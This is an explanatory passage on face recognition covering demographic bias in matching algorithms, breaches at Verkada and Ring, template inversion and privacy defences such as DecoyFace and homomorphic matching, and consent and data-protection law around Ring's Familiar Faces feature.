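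In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that bias remained and that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### What can reduce the differences

Better cameras and lighting mainly reduce misses. A doorbell that exposes each face correctly will recognise its owner's friends more evenly across skin colours, but it can't be expected to remove false matches that occur even between high-quality portraits. NIST also says that poor pictures may increase or reduce the differences in false match rates between populations, depending on the algorithm.

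Developers can try to reduce the differences in the network itself by training it on more varied data. The lower error rates of Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces suggest that the data matter, and Microsoft's gender classifier became much more accurate for Black women after the company balanced its training data. But including the same number of faces from each group does not guarantee equal accuracy. BUPT-Balancedface, a public collection, has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, yet researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures. In some experiments, networks trained on balanced data still performed unequally, and less balanced data sometimes gave fairer results. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining difference comes from it.

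Generated faces could fill gaps in a training set, since a developer can produce as many as needed from any group. But the image generator must first have learned enough variety. If its training pictures included few West African women over 65, it may generate thousands of new faces for that group that are too similar to be much use for training.

Developers can also train an algorithm to equalise false match rates between groups. NIST attributes uneven rates to developers not doing this and to training data that is not diverse enough. An ArcFace-style method could, for example, require a wider margin between people from a group whose templates lie close together. The developer would need to know each training subject's group, and equal rates in training would not guarantee equal rates for people outside the training data.

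Some search algorithms reduce the differences after the neural network has processed the images. In 2019, Grother and colleagues found several highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Adjusting match scores based on the other faces in the gallery is one plausible way to do this.

The simplest remedy for an operator is to raise the threshold. NIST advises setting it for the group with the highest FPIR, which keeps every other group at or below the chosen rate. A higher threshold also causes more misses, and these too may be uneven across groups. When the laboratory set Cognitec's threshold high enough to remove all false positives, the software still found 99 percent of enrolled Asian men but only 83 percent of Black men.

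Separate thresholds for each group could avoid some of that problem, but the system would first have to decide which group a face belongs to, and it would make mistakes, particularly with people of mixed ancestry. The operator would also be treating people differently by apparent race or sex, which is hard to defend at a shop door or a police checkpoint.

Compressing a network to run on a camera may also reduce accuracy most for groups whose members the full-sized network already distinguishes poorly. Setyawan and colleagues found that smaller networks lose little accuracy on easy pairs and more on difficult ones.

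Whether a gap widens can depend on how it is measured. In the bell-curve example, group A had one false match in 100,000 comparisons and group B had about 55. Suppose compression widens the spread of both groups' scores by a tenth while the threshold stays the same. The rates rise to about 5 and 150 per 100,000, so the ratio falls from 55 to less than 30, while the absolute difference nearly triples. A manufacturer has to measure both error rates for each group on the compressed network, because an average accuracy figure would hide the change.

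The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies that had submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Idemia, Toshiba and ROC reduced their false match ratios by region, sex and age. SenseTime, a Chinese company, increased all three, and the other four had mixed results. All eight were improving their overall accuracy, so greater accuracy alone evidently does not ensure fairer results.

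### Small differences in the best products

The Security Industry Association argues that critics exaggerate the problem. Citing the 2019 tests, it lists six companies whose search algorithms had no detectable differences in false positives between groups, including suppliers to the FBI and US border authorities. It also points out that most error rates were low in absolute terms. Only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1 percent for any group in the mugshot tests. In one example, the rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men but still only 0.1 percent.

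A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for unlocking a door, but in a search of 1,000 people it produces an average of one false match per search. NIST makes the same point in response to the objection that the numbers are small.

The association's argument is stronger when it questions the largest ratios. One of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1 percent for people from Somalia and 0.07 percent for people from neighbouring Ethiopia. Ethnic differences seem unlikely to explain a fourteenfold gap, and errors in the photographs or labels may have contributed. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5, but he gave no published data for this figure.

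The results for the best algorithms are useful to a buyer only if the product contains one of them. Companies choose whether to take part in NIST's tests, and the algorithms they submit may be prototypes. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, British police were still using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, although the company had since updated it several times. The buyer also needs to know the threshold and to test with a gallery like the one it will use. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) calls on all police forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of a watchlist. A householder with a doorbell camera has no practical way to run such a test, and Amazon has not published its own tests of Ring's feature.

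## What stored face data reveals and how it can be protected

A face recognition system can harm people even when it makes no errors, because it stores face data that others may obtain. An outsider can break in, or an employee can look at recordings without a good reason. How much they learn depends on whether the system stores video, face crops or templates, and on who can decrypt them.

### Points of exposure

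| Point | Who might get in | What they could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Camera or home hub | A thief, or an intruder who takes over its software | Live video, any gallery stored there, a way into the owner's network |
| Network connection | Anyone who intercepts the traffic | Unencrypted video, face crops or templates |
| Customer's account | Anyone with the password | One customer's video and named faces |
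| Cloud database | Outside attackers | Many customers' recordings and templates |
| Staff tools | Employees, contractors, and anyone who steals their login details | The same data, already decrypted |
| Matching server | The company that runs it | Every face that arrives, and the result of each search |

A camera that does all its processing locally removes most of the points where an attacker could reach face data, although a thief can still steal the camera. When matching happens in the cloud, the server is the hardest part to protect because it normally has to read face templates to compare them. Security researchers call a server "honest but curious" if it does its job correctly but its operator also studies the data that passes through.

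### The Verkada breach

Verkada, a Californian company, sells security cameras to organisations such as schools and hospitals and stores their footage in Amazon's cloud. Its customers can search the footage for a person by face, or filter it by sex and clothing colour.

In March 2021 attackers got into a server that Verkada's support team used to change settings on many cameras at once (Verkada, 2021). The server was open to the internet and held an administrator's login details. The attackers used these to enter the web tool that lets support staff see a customer's cameras. Fortune (2021) called their methods unsophisticated.

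According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), the attackers had access to more than 150,000 live cameras and watched patients in psychiatric hospitals and prisoners in their cells. Verkada's incident report estimates that they opened at most 4,530 cameras through the support tool and that the breach affected 97 of about 6,000 customers. The 4,530 figure is lower because it counts only the cameras the attackers may have looked through, rather than all those they could access. Verkada's logs were too sparse to establish exactly how much live video the attackers watched.

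The attackers also used the customers' search tool to run 15 searches for images of people in five organisations. In four of these, the results may have included text labels that customers had attached to a person's picture. The attackers sent commands to 25 cameras as well, but only to request basic information. One of the hackers told Fortune that the ability to send commands was a built-in feature and could in some cases have given them access to customers' own networks. Verkada found no sign that anyone had used it that way.

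The Department of Justice alleges that Verkada did not notice the intrusion until a news outlet asked about it. The company then cut off the attackers within two hours. In a 2024 settlement, it agreed to a security programme with outside audits and a payment of $2.95 million. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained that the payment was for unlawful marketing emails, not the breach. Verkada disputes the allegations.

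### Staff access at Ring

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), before September 2017 Ring let every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine watch every customer's videos, which it stored unencrypted. That summer, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A colleague reported him, but her supervisor at first told her that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring did not monitor such access until 2019, so it cannot know how many other employees did the same.

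Between January 2019 and March 2020, attackers broke into the accounts of more than 55,000 of Ring's American customers by guessing passwords or trying ones leaked from other websites. Ring began offering a second login step in May 2019, but fewer than 2 percent of customers turned it on that year.

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations and agreed to pay $5.8 million, according to the FTC. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), Ring also had to delete all "face embeddings" collected before March 2018, a term that covers any numbers derived from a picture of a face. The order thus treats templates as personal data worth destroying in their own right. Its encryption rule, however, mentions only recordings. (Ring says it does encrypt the face profiles in its current feature.)

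### Why a template is not anonymous

A template can link records about the same person because developers train the network to give each person a distinctive set of numbers. This works even though the template contains no name and nobody could recognise a face by reading its 512 numbers.

Suppose a gym and a pharmacy use the same recognition software, and someone obtains both galleries, each with 10,000 templates and no names. Comparing every template in one gallery with every template in the other takes 100 million comparisons, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. At a false match rate of one in a million, about 100 of the resulting links would be wrong. If 500 people use both businesses and the software finds 99 percent of them, 495 links would be right. Whoever holds the files would know which gym members visit the pharmacy, and could name any of them with one labelled photograph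 of that person.

The two businesses would be somewhat safer if they used software from different developers, because templates from different networks are not comparable. But an attacker could get around this by reconstructing a face from one business's template and running the picture through the other's network.

Templates can also reveal sex and age. A network learns to use whatever stays the same across photographs of one person, which nearly always includes sex. NIST found that people rarely match someone from another region, which suggests that templates from the same region lie closer together. If so, a simple classifier could estimate a person's origin from the template alone. *StickFigure* cites attacks of this kind, which extract personal attributes from the numbers inside a network, as a reason not to send such numbers from a home camera at all.

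### Turning the numbers back into a face

Template inversion produces a picture of a face from a template. The attacker uses a second neural network trained on many pairs of photographs and templates. The picture may have the wrong hair or background, but the attack still succeeds if a recognition system or an acquaintance identifies the person.

A camera can run only the first layers of a face recognition network and send the resulting numbers, called intermediate features, to a server that runs the rest. In *DecoyFace*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct faces from such features after applying seven earlier defences. They used two attacks, one with a standard image-to-image network (a U-Net) and one with flow matching, a technique from modern image generators. The table gives the share of all attempts on LFW photographs in which the reconstruction contained a detectable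 face and a separate recognition network matched it to the right person.

| Defence | U-Net attack | Flow-matching attack |
|---|---|---|
| DCTDP, DuetFace, Cloak and AdvFace | over 99% each | over 99% each |
| MinusFace | 73% | 30% |
| FracFace | 58% | 53% |
| FaceObfuscator | 0% | 0% |

Four of the seven defences were practically useless against these attacks. FaceObfuscator stopped both attacks, but only when the attacker intercepted the features on their way to the server. When Ren and colleagues attacked the features after the server had restored them for recognition, 79 percent of attempts revealed the right person.

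These rates probably overstate the danger to a finished template. Ren and colleagues' features contain 200,704 numbers (64 × 56 × 56), over five times as many as an aligned colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels, so they retain much of the picture. A finished template has only 512 numbers, and the attacker's network has to fill in more of the face from what it has learned about faces in general. The test was also fairly easy to pass, since the reconstruction only had to resemble the right person more than anyone else in the test set. However, Ren and colleagues had to rebuild three of the defences, including FaceObfuscator, from published descriptions, and the originals may perform differently.

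### Why a leaked face cannot be replaced

Customers can change a leaked password and use a different one for each service, but they have the same face for all of them. The best algorithms can also match photographs of an adult taken twelve years apart, so a template stolen today could still identify its owner in the late 2030s.

Companies can't protect faces the way they protect passwords. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. At login, it hashes the new entry and checks that the two hashes are identical. This fails with faces because two photographs of one person never produce identical templates, and even a tiny difference in the input produces a completely different hash. A recognition system therefore has to store data it can compare for similarity, which also makes that data useful to a thief.

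If stored face data leaks, the records linked to a face template can matter more than the template itself. They may show that someone was at a certain clinic on a certain day, or is on a shop's list of suspected thieves. The template may add little to what others know about the person's appearance, since anyone can photograph a passer-by and many people have posted pictures of themselves online.

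### Encryption in transit and in storage

Ordinary encryption scrambles data so that it can't be read without a key. It protects a face template on its way to the server and on the server's disks. Modern processors have circuits for encryption, so it takes very little computing time and there is hardly any reason to leave it out.

Encryption stops protecting data when the system needs to read it. An ordinary server has to decrypt two face templates to compare them. A support tool decrypts video to show it to staff, and does the same for an intruder logged in as a staff member. In the Verkada breach, the password for the support scripts was also encrypted, but the attackers were working from a server with permission to use the key, so they used Amazon's key service to decrypt it. At that point, limits on staff access and good logs would have helped more than stronger encryption.

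### Revocable templates

ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard for protecting biometric information, sets out what a protected template should achieve:

- Irreversibility: nobody can recover the face or the original template from it.
- Unlinkability: nobody can tell whether protected templates in two databases belong to the same person.
- Renewability: the operator can cancel a leaked template and issue a different one for the same face.

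One simple method is to rotate all the templates in a database by the same secret amount. A rotation in 512 dimensions changes every number but preserves the angles between templates, so matching works exactly as before. Each database uses a different rotation, and the operator chooses a new one after a leak. This makes the templates renewable, and unlinkable as long as the rotations stay secret. However, the templates are still reversible, because anyone who steals them along with the rotation can recover the originals.

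Methods that discard information are harder to reverse. *Head Count* (Marzani, van Ede and colleagues, 2026) describes one for counting crowds. The software places 64, 128 or 256 random planes through the space of templates and records which side of each plane a template lies on as a 0 or a 1. On average, the share of bits that differ between two templates is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two templates of the same person that are 30 degrees apart therefore differ in about 17 percent of their bits on average, while templates of two strangers that are 90 degrees apart differ in half.

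A fuzzy extractor then turns the bits into a fixed key. When it first processes a face, it produces the key and some public "helper data", which work like the error-correcting codes that let a player read a scratched disc. A later picture of the same person yields the same key if its bits are close enough. Marzani and colleagues tested this on 130 people with 128 planes:

| Share of bits allowed to differ | People whose key the software reproduced | Keys reproduced from the wrong person |
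|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | practically none |
| 15% | 78% | practically none |
| 20% | 95% | practically none |
| 25% | 99% | practically none |

The allowed difference is a threshold under another name, and on a larger population a loose setting would presumably start to confuse people.

The false match rate also limits how secure any such scheme can be. An attacker who has the stored data and can check whether a guess is right can try one photograph after another. At a false match rate of one in a million, about a million strangers' faces should be enough to find one that works, and a password that can be guessed in a million tries is weak. Renewal makes the stolen record worthless, but someone who has already reconstructed the face can present it to the new system, unless that system checks for a live person.

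### Matching templates without decrypting them

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. To compare two templates, the server computes their dot product by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results.

A toy version uses templates of two whole numbers. (A real system first scales up its decimals and rounds them to whole numbers.) The secret key is 1,009. To encrypt a number, its owner adds a random multiple of the key, so 3 might become 3 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,048.

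| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| New face | 3 | 1 |
| New face, encrypted | 5,048 | 8,073 |
| Stored face | 2 | 4 |
| Stored face, encrypted | 3,029 | 7,067 |
| Server's product | 15,290,392 | 57,051,891 |

The server adds its two products and returns 72,342,283, without seeing any of the original numbers. The key holder divides this by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, 10, which is the correct dot product (3 × 2 + 1 × 4). The method works because the multiples of the key that were added to the original numbers contribute only multiples of the key to the server's result, and these leave no remainder.

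This toy example is not secure, because anyone who knows a few of the hidden numbers can work out the key. Real schemes also mix in small random errors, which grow with every calculation. Much of the extra work goes into limiting these errors.

A secure scheme hides the templates and the score from the server, a stronger guarantee than ordinary encryption gives, but it takes more computing time. A plain search of the Ilford watchlist takes 16,843 × 512, or about 8.6 million, multiplications per face. Each is far slower under encryption, although engineers can offset some of this by packing many numbers into one encrypted block. Song, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Behavior Recognition System via Edge-Cloud Collaboration*, consider the method too computationally demanding for real-time alerts from large camera networks, but they give no measurements.

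The key holder can still read the result, so the encryption doesn't protect anyone from a company that both runs the server and holds the key. Exact scores can also reveal a stored template. Each score gives one equation in the template's 512 unknown numbers, so someone who can choose the probes and collect enough scores can solve for the template. A system that returns only "match" or "no match" reveals much less.

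Marzani and colleagues designed a system that reveals even less. It estimates how many people pass both of two cameras, for example to plan for crowds. Each camera records its visitors' keys as 1s in a long row of bits, encrypts the row and sends it to a server. The server calculates the encrypted dot product of the two rows, which counts the positions where both have a 1. The client decrypts this total to estimate the number of people in common, but gets no list of who they were. The experiment tested only the step that produces the keys. The design also assumes that the cameras follow the protocol, because if one submitted a row for just one person, the count could be used to track that person.

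### Secure hardware and federated training

Some processors have a sealed area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. In a phone, it can hold the owner's template. In a data centre, the server can decrypt templates inside this area, compare them and release only the result. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program running there, which a customer can check before sending any faces. Comparing templates this way is much faster than using homomorphic encryption because they are decrypted first. However, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such areas by measuring timing or power use, or by tampering with the hardware.

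Federated training lets developers train a network without collecting the photographs. Each device trains a copy of the network on its own pictures and sends only the changes to a server, which averages them into a new shared version. According to Song and colleagues, each device needs a lot of computing power and a stable connection. For a network with 43.6 million settings, such as the ResNet50 in the earlier comparison, each device would need to send about 174 MB per round without compression, while uploading 200 face crops takes 1 MB.

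Researchers have also reconstructed training images from the updates sent during federated training. In face recognition, an update can expose a person's template as well. If Chris appears on only one household's camera and the update includes the centre that ArcFace-style training has learned for him, the server receives something close to his template. Federated training also does not protect him once the network is in use, because the system still compares his face with a gallery.

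### DecoyFace and the false trail

Ren and colleagues designed DecoyFace, published in July 2026, for cameras that send intermediate features. Earlier defences try to make an attacker's reconstruction fail. DecoyFace instead makes the reconstruction show a believable face of somebody else, so that the attacker doesn't realise there is a defence to overcome.

They consider two opponents. One intercepts the features on the way to the server and can feed pictures of their own into the camera's part of the network, but can't see its internal settings. The other is an honest-but-curious server that knows how to restore the features for recognition. The method works as follows:

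1. In advance, the developer trains a practice attack and finds which directions in the features affect its reconstructions most. These 32 directions form the sensitive part, and the other 32 form the remainder.
2. When a visitor arrives, the camera replaces the sensitive part of their features with that of another person, the decoy.
3. It divides the remainder into 16 groups, keeps three of the visitor's and fills the other 13 from a collection of 5,000 faces.
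4. It multiplies everything by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8, and sends the result.
5. The server removes the sensitive part, and the decoy with it, corrects the scale and runs the rest of the network.

The server can remove the decoy completely because the two parts are at right angles to each other. It has trained its half of the network to recognise people from the little information about them that remains.

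DecoyFace correctly classified 99.77 percent of LFW pairs. On the harder IJB-C set, at a false match rate of one in 10,000, it accepted 93.35 percent of genuine pairs. DuetFace accepted 95.51 percent but leaks nearly every face. On LFW, the U-Net attack on DecoyFace revealed the right person in 2.9 percent of attempts and the flow-matching attack in 0.7 percent. An attack from the server's side succeeded in 0.04 percent of attempts.

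These are much better results than those of the earlier defences, but they depend on a delicate setting. On CPLFW, a set of pairs with different head poses, Ren and colleagues varied how many of the visitor's 16 groups the camera keeps:

| Groups kept | Pairs judged correctly | Reconstructions showing the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 91.2% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 91.2% | 83.5% |

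A single extra group removes most of the protection, and leaving out the random scaling in step 4 raises the leakage from 2.6 to 73 percent. These two attacks failed, but the margins are so narrow that a somewhat better one might succeed.

The result for the curious server means only that it can't draw a recognisable picture of the visitor from the restored features. The server still computes a template of the real visitor, and Ren and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could invert that template. About 30 percent of the reconstructions on CPLFW matched the chosen decoy and most of the others matched some other person, so anyone who trusted a reconstruction might blame an innocent person. Using generated faces as decoys would be safer.

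The features also take more data to send, about 0.8 MB per face as uncompressed four-byte numbers, compared with 5 KB for a face crop and 2 KB for a finished template. A camera powerful enough to run the whole network could send an encrypted template instead.

### Cameras that do not send a face

The camera described in *StickFigure* avoids the problem by sending neither face images nor templates. A small chip in the camera locates 12 points on the body, such as the head, elbows and knees, and then discards the image. The camera sends a 76-byte record of these points about eight times a second. Even a 144-by-144-pixel frame is over 500 times larger, so a future version could block any message too large to be one of these records. For now, this protection depends on the camera's software, which a manufacturer could replace.

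The system is designed for private rooms, for instance to monitor an elderly person who lives alone. It named the right activity out of 20 in 75 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for a much larger system that also works from skeletons. Since both systems leave out the face, the gap comes from fitting the software onto a small chip. In a 40-minute test that distinguished four states, it scored 96 percent on a measure that counts both missed and false detections.

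Such a camera can no longer tell an owner who is at the door, or distinguish a carer from a burglar. It can't read text or identify an object in someone's hand, and it offers little help to police who want to know what an intruder looked like. It also works best with one person in view. Skeletons are not fully anonymous either, because body proportions and gait differ between people, and the paper acknowledges that skeletons carry no formal guarantee of privacy. If a home has only one resident, it is clear whose nights and bathroom visits the record describes, even without a face.

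The camera described in *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the scene. Meant for places such as restrooms and changing rooms, it erases people from the picture and sends the empty background and their poses to the cloud. The cloud software draws anonymous figures in their place so that a manager can see whether somebody pushed someone or fell. If the software misses a person when erasing, that person remains visible in the background. The report says that reconstructing the original image is mathematically impossible but describes no attempt to do it. Such a test would be useful because the FaceObfuscator defence stopped every outside attack but still exposed most faces to the server.

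Removing identifying details at the camera also prevents its owner from recognising people. Encryption, revocable templates and decoys are meant to keep recognition working for whoever holds the right account or key. With all of them in place, a Ring owner could still label a courier's face with a name, and a police force could still receive an alert when any of the 16,843 people on its list walked past. These protections work the same way whether or not the operator has a good reason to look for someone, so limiting whom operators may enrol and search for requires something other than cryptography.

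## Consent, retention and data protection law

Law is the usual way to limit whom an operator may enrol, and many privacy laws rely on consent. Home cameras make consent awkward because the person who turns on recognition is often a stranger to the person whose face the software measures. Ring's Familiar Faces, which announces recognised visitors by name, has become the main test of how companies and courts handle this problem.

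### From the doorstep to the library

Ring launched Familiar Faces in the United States on 9 December 2025 and in the United Kingdom in April 2026. It is off by default. According to Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025), an owner needs a Premium subscription and a 2K or 4K camera to use it. Ring suggests naming family members, neighbours and "regular delivery drivers".

Ring's limit of 50 profiles restricts how many people the library holds, but not how many faces the servers process, since they have to check every face that comes close enough to the camera against the saved profiles. Blink, Amazon's other camera brand, has a similar feature. According to Blink's support page *AI Feature*, named and unnamed people both count towards the limit. If 40 new faces a day came close enough to a Blink camera, its library would be full on the second day.

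### How long an unnamed face stays

Amazon has given two accounts of how long it keeps data on people whom the owner never names. In answers that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published on 4 November 2025, Amazon wrote that it removes an unnamed profile if the person does not reappear within the customer's video retention period of 30 to 180 days. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts on 21 November, Ring (2025) wrote that the feature removes the data "after 30 days". Ring did not mention the video retention period or what happens if the person reappears.

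Ring gave the 30-day figure again at launch. *Your Face on File* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post on smart doorbells, reports that Ring's help page promises removal after 30 days without a recognition, and Blink has the same rule. The 30 days therefore probably restart at each visit. Ring may have changed the rule after answering the senator, or simplified it in that answer.

The table shows how many days of the year the system would hold an unnamed visitor's template under each reading. The visitor first comes on the first day of the year, and any visit after a deletion creates a new entry.

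| Visitor | Deleted 30 days after entry | Deleted 30 days after latest visit | Deleted 180 days after latest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes once | 30 | 30 | 180 |
| Comes every 60 days | 185 | 185 | 365 |
| Comes every week | 315 | 365 | 365 |

Amazon's two answers on how long it keeps a face can differ by as much as five months for someone who visits once. The difference hardly matters for a courier who comes every week, because even under the strictest rule the face stays on file for most of the year.

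Ring and Blink keep data on named people for longer. Ring told Markey that it keeps this data until the customer deletes it, while Blink deletes every profile after 180 days without a recognition. The complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), a lawsuit over the feature, attributes a 180-day limit to Ring too, but disputes that the company follows it. Sigwalt's lawyers point out that an owner can cancel a subscription, return later and find recognition working again with the old profiles. That would break a 180-day limit only if the owner had been away for more than 180 days, which the complaint does not establish.

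### Consent, training and deletion requests

Markey asked how Ring would obtain informed consent from everyone its cameras capture, including passers-by and delivery workers. Ring replied that customers agree to follow the law, and that an in-app message reminds them that the law may require consent. When Markey also asked how Ring would notify people as they approached a house, Ring referred him to the same answer. Amazon had given EFF much the same reply.

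This leaves the householder responsible for getting consent. The householder can ask a sister or a babysitter but not, as SmarterArticles notes, the courier who will come next Tuesday. A sign beside the bell would warn visitors too late, because the camera can recognise a face from several feet away. A sign at the gate would warn them in time, but a courier who objected to face recognition could not deliver the parcel.

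Amazon answered EFF's question about model training with an unqualified no. Ring told Markey in a letter that it does not use "its customers' biometric data" to train models, except for limited data sets from participants who have expressly consented, for example in beta trials. Markey had asked about everyone subject to recognition, and most people at a customer's door are not customers, though Ring may have meant to include them. If a beta tester shares recordings, the tester's consent does not cover the visitors who appear in them.

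Ring says people who appear in someone else's recording should contact the device's owner to request deletion. Markey's office objected that drivers might have to make separate requests at hundreds or thousands of homes. Amazon says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. If a tenth of those homes used face recognition, a driver would have to contact at least 15 households after one shift, and would not know which ones they were.

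Amazon told EFF that Ring did not have the technical capability to find every camera that had detected a particular person if police demanded it. Separate face libraries protect people from that kind of search, but they also mean that Amazon may be unable to find and delete every copy of a courier's template at once, even if it wanted to.

Ring says it tests the feature across gender, ethnicity, age and differences in appearance before deployment, but it does not publish detailed results. When asked about privacy assessments or third-party audits, Ring described only assessments by its own teams. Visitors therefore have to rely on Ring's own statements about accuracy and storage.

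### Where Google and Apple keep face data

Google's Nest cameras offer familiar face detection. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* tells owners that they might need visitors' consent. It also says that the system uses signals such as body size and clothing colour when a face is not visible, so turning away from the lens may not be enough to avoid recognition.

According to SmarterArticles, the companies mainly reassure customers that face data stays on the device. This fits newer Nest cameras, though older ones relied on Google's servers. It does not fit Ring, whose face recognition feature stores profiles in the cloud. Ring owners also have to choose between that feature and the company's end-to-end encryption, which would prevent Ring's servers from accessing the video.

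In October 2026, Apple announced its own home cameras and a video doorbell that recognise familiar faces. Apple's HomeKit Secure Video already analyses footage from other makers' cameras on a hub in the home, such as an Apple TV, and encrypts stored recordings so that Apple can't view them. If the new cameras keep this design, Apple will hold far less face data than Amazon does.

Local storage may also change who is legally responsible. An Illinois appeal court ruled in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022) that Apple did not collect or possess customers' Face ID data, because the data stayed on their own phones and under their control. A maker of home cameras could make the same argument. But the phone owners in that case had enrolled themselves, while a courier has no control over somebody else's doorbell. If a court decided that only the householder had collected the face template, the courier would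 have to sue someone they deliver to instead of the manufacturer.

### Written consent in Illinois

The Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Illinois passed in 2008, is the strictest American law on the subject. It covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but not an ordinary photograph. Before a company collects such a scan, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

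Companies take the Illinois law seriously because individuals can sue. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

In 2023 the same court decided that every scan was a separate violation. The case concerned fingerprint scans of staff at White Castle, a hamburger chain, which estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 people. In August 2024 the legislature limited damages to one violation per person when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from that person by the same method. The amendment also allows electronic signatures.

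For a courier who calls at one door 250 times a year, the change cuts the possible damages for negligence from $250,000 to $1,000. For a million bystanders, the total would still be $1 billion. Electronic signatures make it easier to get a release from an employee or an app user, but they are of little use with someone who has no account and is walking up a path.

Neither Ring nor Google offers the feature in Illinois, and an earlier case suggests why. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that people who did not own Ring doorbells sued the company under the Illinois law for collecting their face data without consent, and that a federal court let the claim go ahead. TNW's *Amazon's Ring is sued over its Familiar Faces facial-recognition feature* dates this to 2022, three years before Familiar Faces.

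### Texas and Portland

Ring also withholds the feature in Texas, Quebec, and Portland, Oregon. Texas law requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing their face geometry for a commercial purpose, though the consent need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation, so the risk depends on how active that office is. It has been very active, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over face recognition in Facebook photographs.

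Texas also sued Google in 2022, partly over face recognition on a Nest smart display. Google settled that and other privacy claims for $1.375 billion in 2025. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* still lists only Illinois as a place where the Nest feature is unavailable. Google and Ring appear to have judged the risk in Texas differently.

Portland's ordinance, in force since 2021, bans private organisations from using face recognition in places of public accommodation, such as shops and hotels. The ban applies even when people consent, with narrow exceptions such as unlocking one's own device. Anyone harmed can sue for their losses or $1,000 per day of violation, whichever is greater.

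Portland's ordinance excludes private residences from its definition of public accommodation, so it does not obviously forbid a doorbell with face recognition on a house. But small businesses also install Ring's cameras outside, and the company may have preferred to withhold the feature from the whole city rather than check each customer's address. Portland residents therefore have more protection from the feature than the ordinance seems to require, and they could lose it if Ring changed its policy.

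### The household exemption in Europe and Britain

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart apply to nearly all personal data, including ordinary video. They have stricter rules for biometric data that an operator processes to identify someone. This data belongs to a special category, along with data about health and religion, and Article 9 prohibits processing it unless one of ten exceptions applies.

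For an ordinary recording, a householder's legitimate interest in protecting the home can be enough if it outweighs the interests of the people on camera. Legitimate interest is not among the ten exceptions that can allow face recognition. Explicit consent is, and a friend could give it, but a passer-by has no opportunity to.

In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. Although the VIPs have all consented, the Board considers the system unlawful unless every other guest has consented too, because the software has to scan all of them to find the VIPs. Familiar Faces works in much the same way, with an owner's friends in place of the VIPs. The Board's guidelines do not bind courts, and British authorities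 no longer have to follow them.

The GDPR exempts "purely personal or household activity", but the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that exemption narrowly in 2014, in a case brought by František Ryneš, a Czech man who had put a camera on his house after his windows were repeatedly broken. The camera recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording helped police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the camera's legality.

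The court ruled that a camera covering even part of a public space is not a purely household activity. It added that national authorities should take account of an owner's interest in protecting property, health and life. *Ryneš* therefore brings many home cameras under data protection law without making them illegal. (The court applied the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the exemption has kept the same key words.)

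In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a dispute between neighbours in Oxfordshire, an English county court considered recordings made by a Ring doorbell. The judge accepted that the owner's interest in preventing crime could justify the doorbell's video of passers-by, but she found the sound recording excessive because it picked up conversations well beyond the area in view. The doorbell did not recognise faces, so the court did not need to consider the stricter rules for biometric data.

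An owner whose camera covers only a private path may still be exempt from the GDPR. This exemption does not extend to Amazon, because the GDPR's preamble states that the regulation applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. Amazon decides how the comparison works and when unnamed profiles expire, and such decisions usually make a company a controller with its own duties, although Amazon may argue that it only follows the owner's instructions.

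A bystander in Europe or Britain can also ask a controller for a copy of their data or for its deletion. A controller that can't tell whose data it holds may refuse until the person supplies enough information to find it. If the data is a face template with no name attached, the person would probably have to send a photograph for the controller to run through face recognition.

### The 2026 lawsuits

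Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington State on 1 June 2026. He says Ring cameras collected his face data without his knowledge when he visited friends and family. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose face the feature has processed. The case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon.com*, and the plaintiffs have filed an amended complaint, according to *Amazon.com Ring Camera Data Privacy Class Action*, a page by Hagens Berman, one of the law firms bringing the case.

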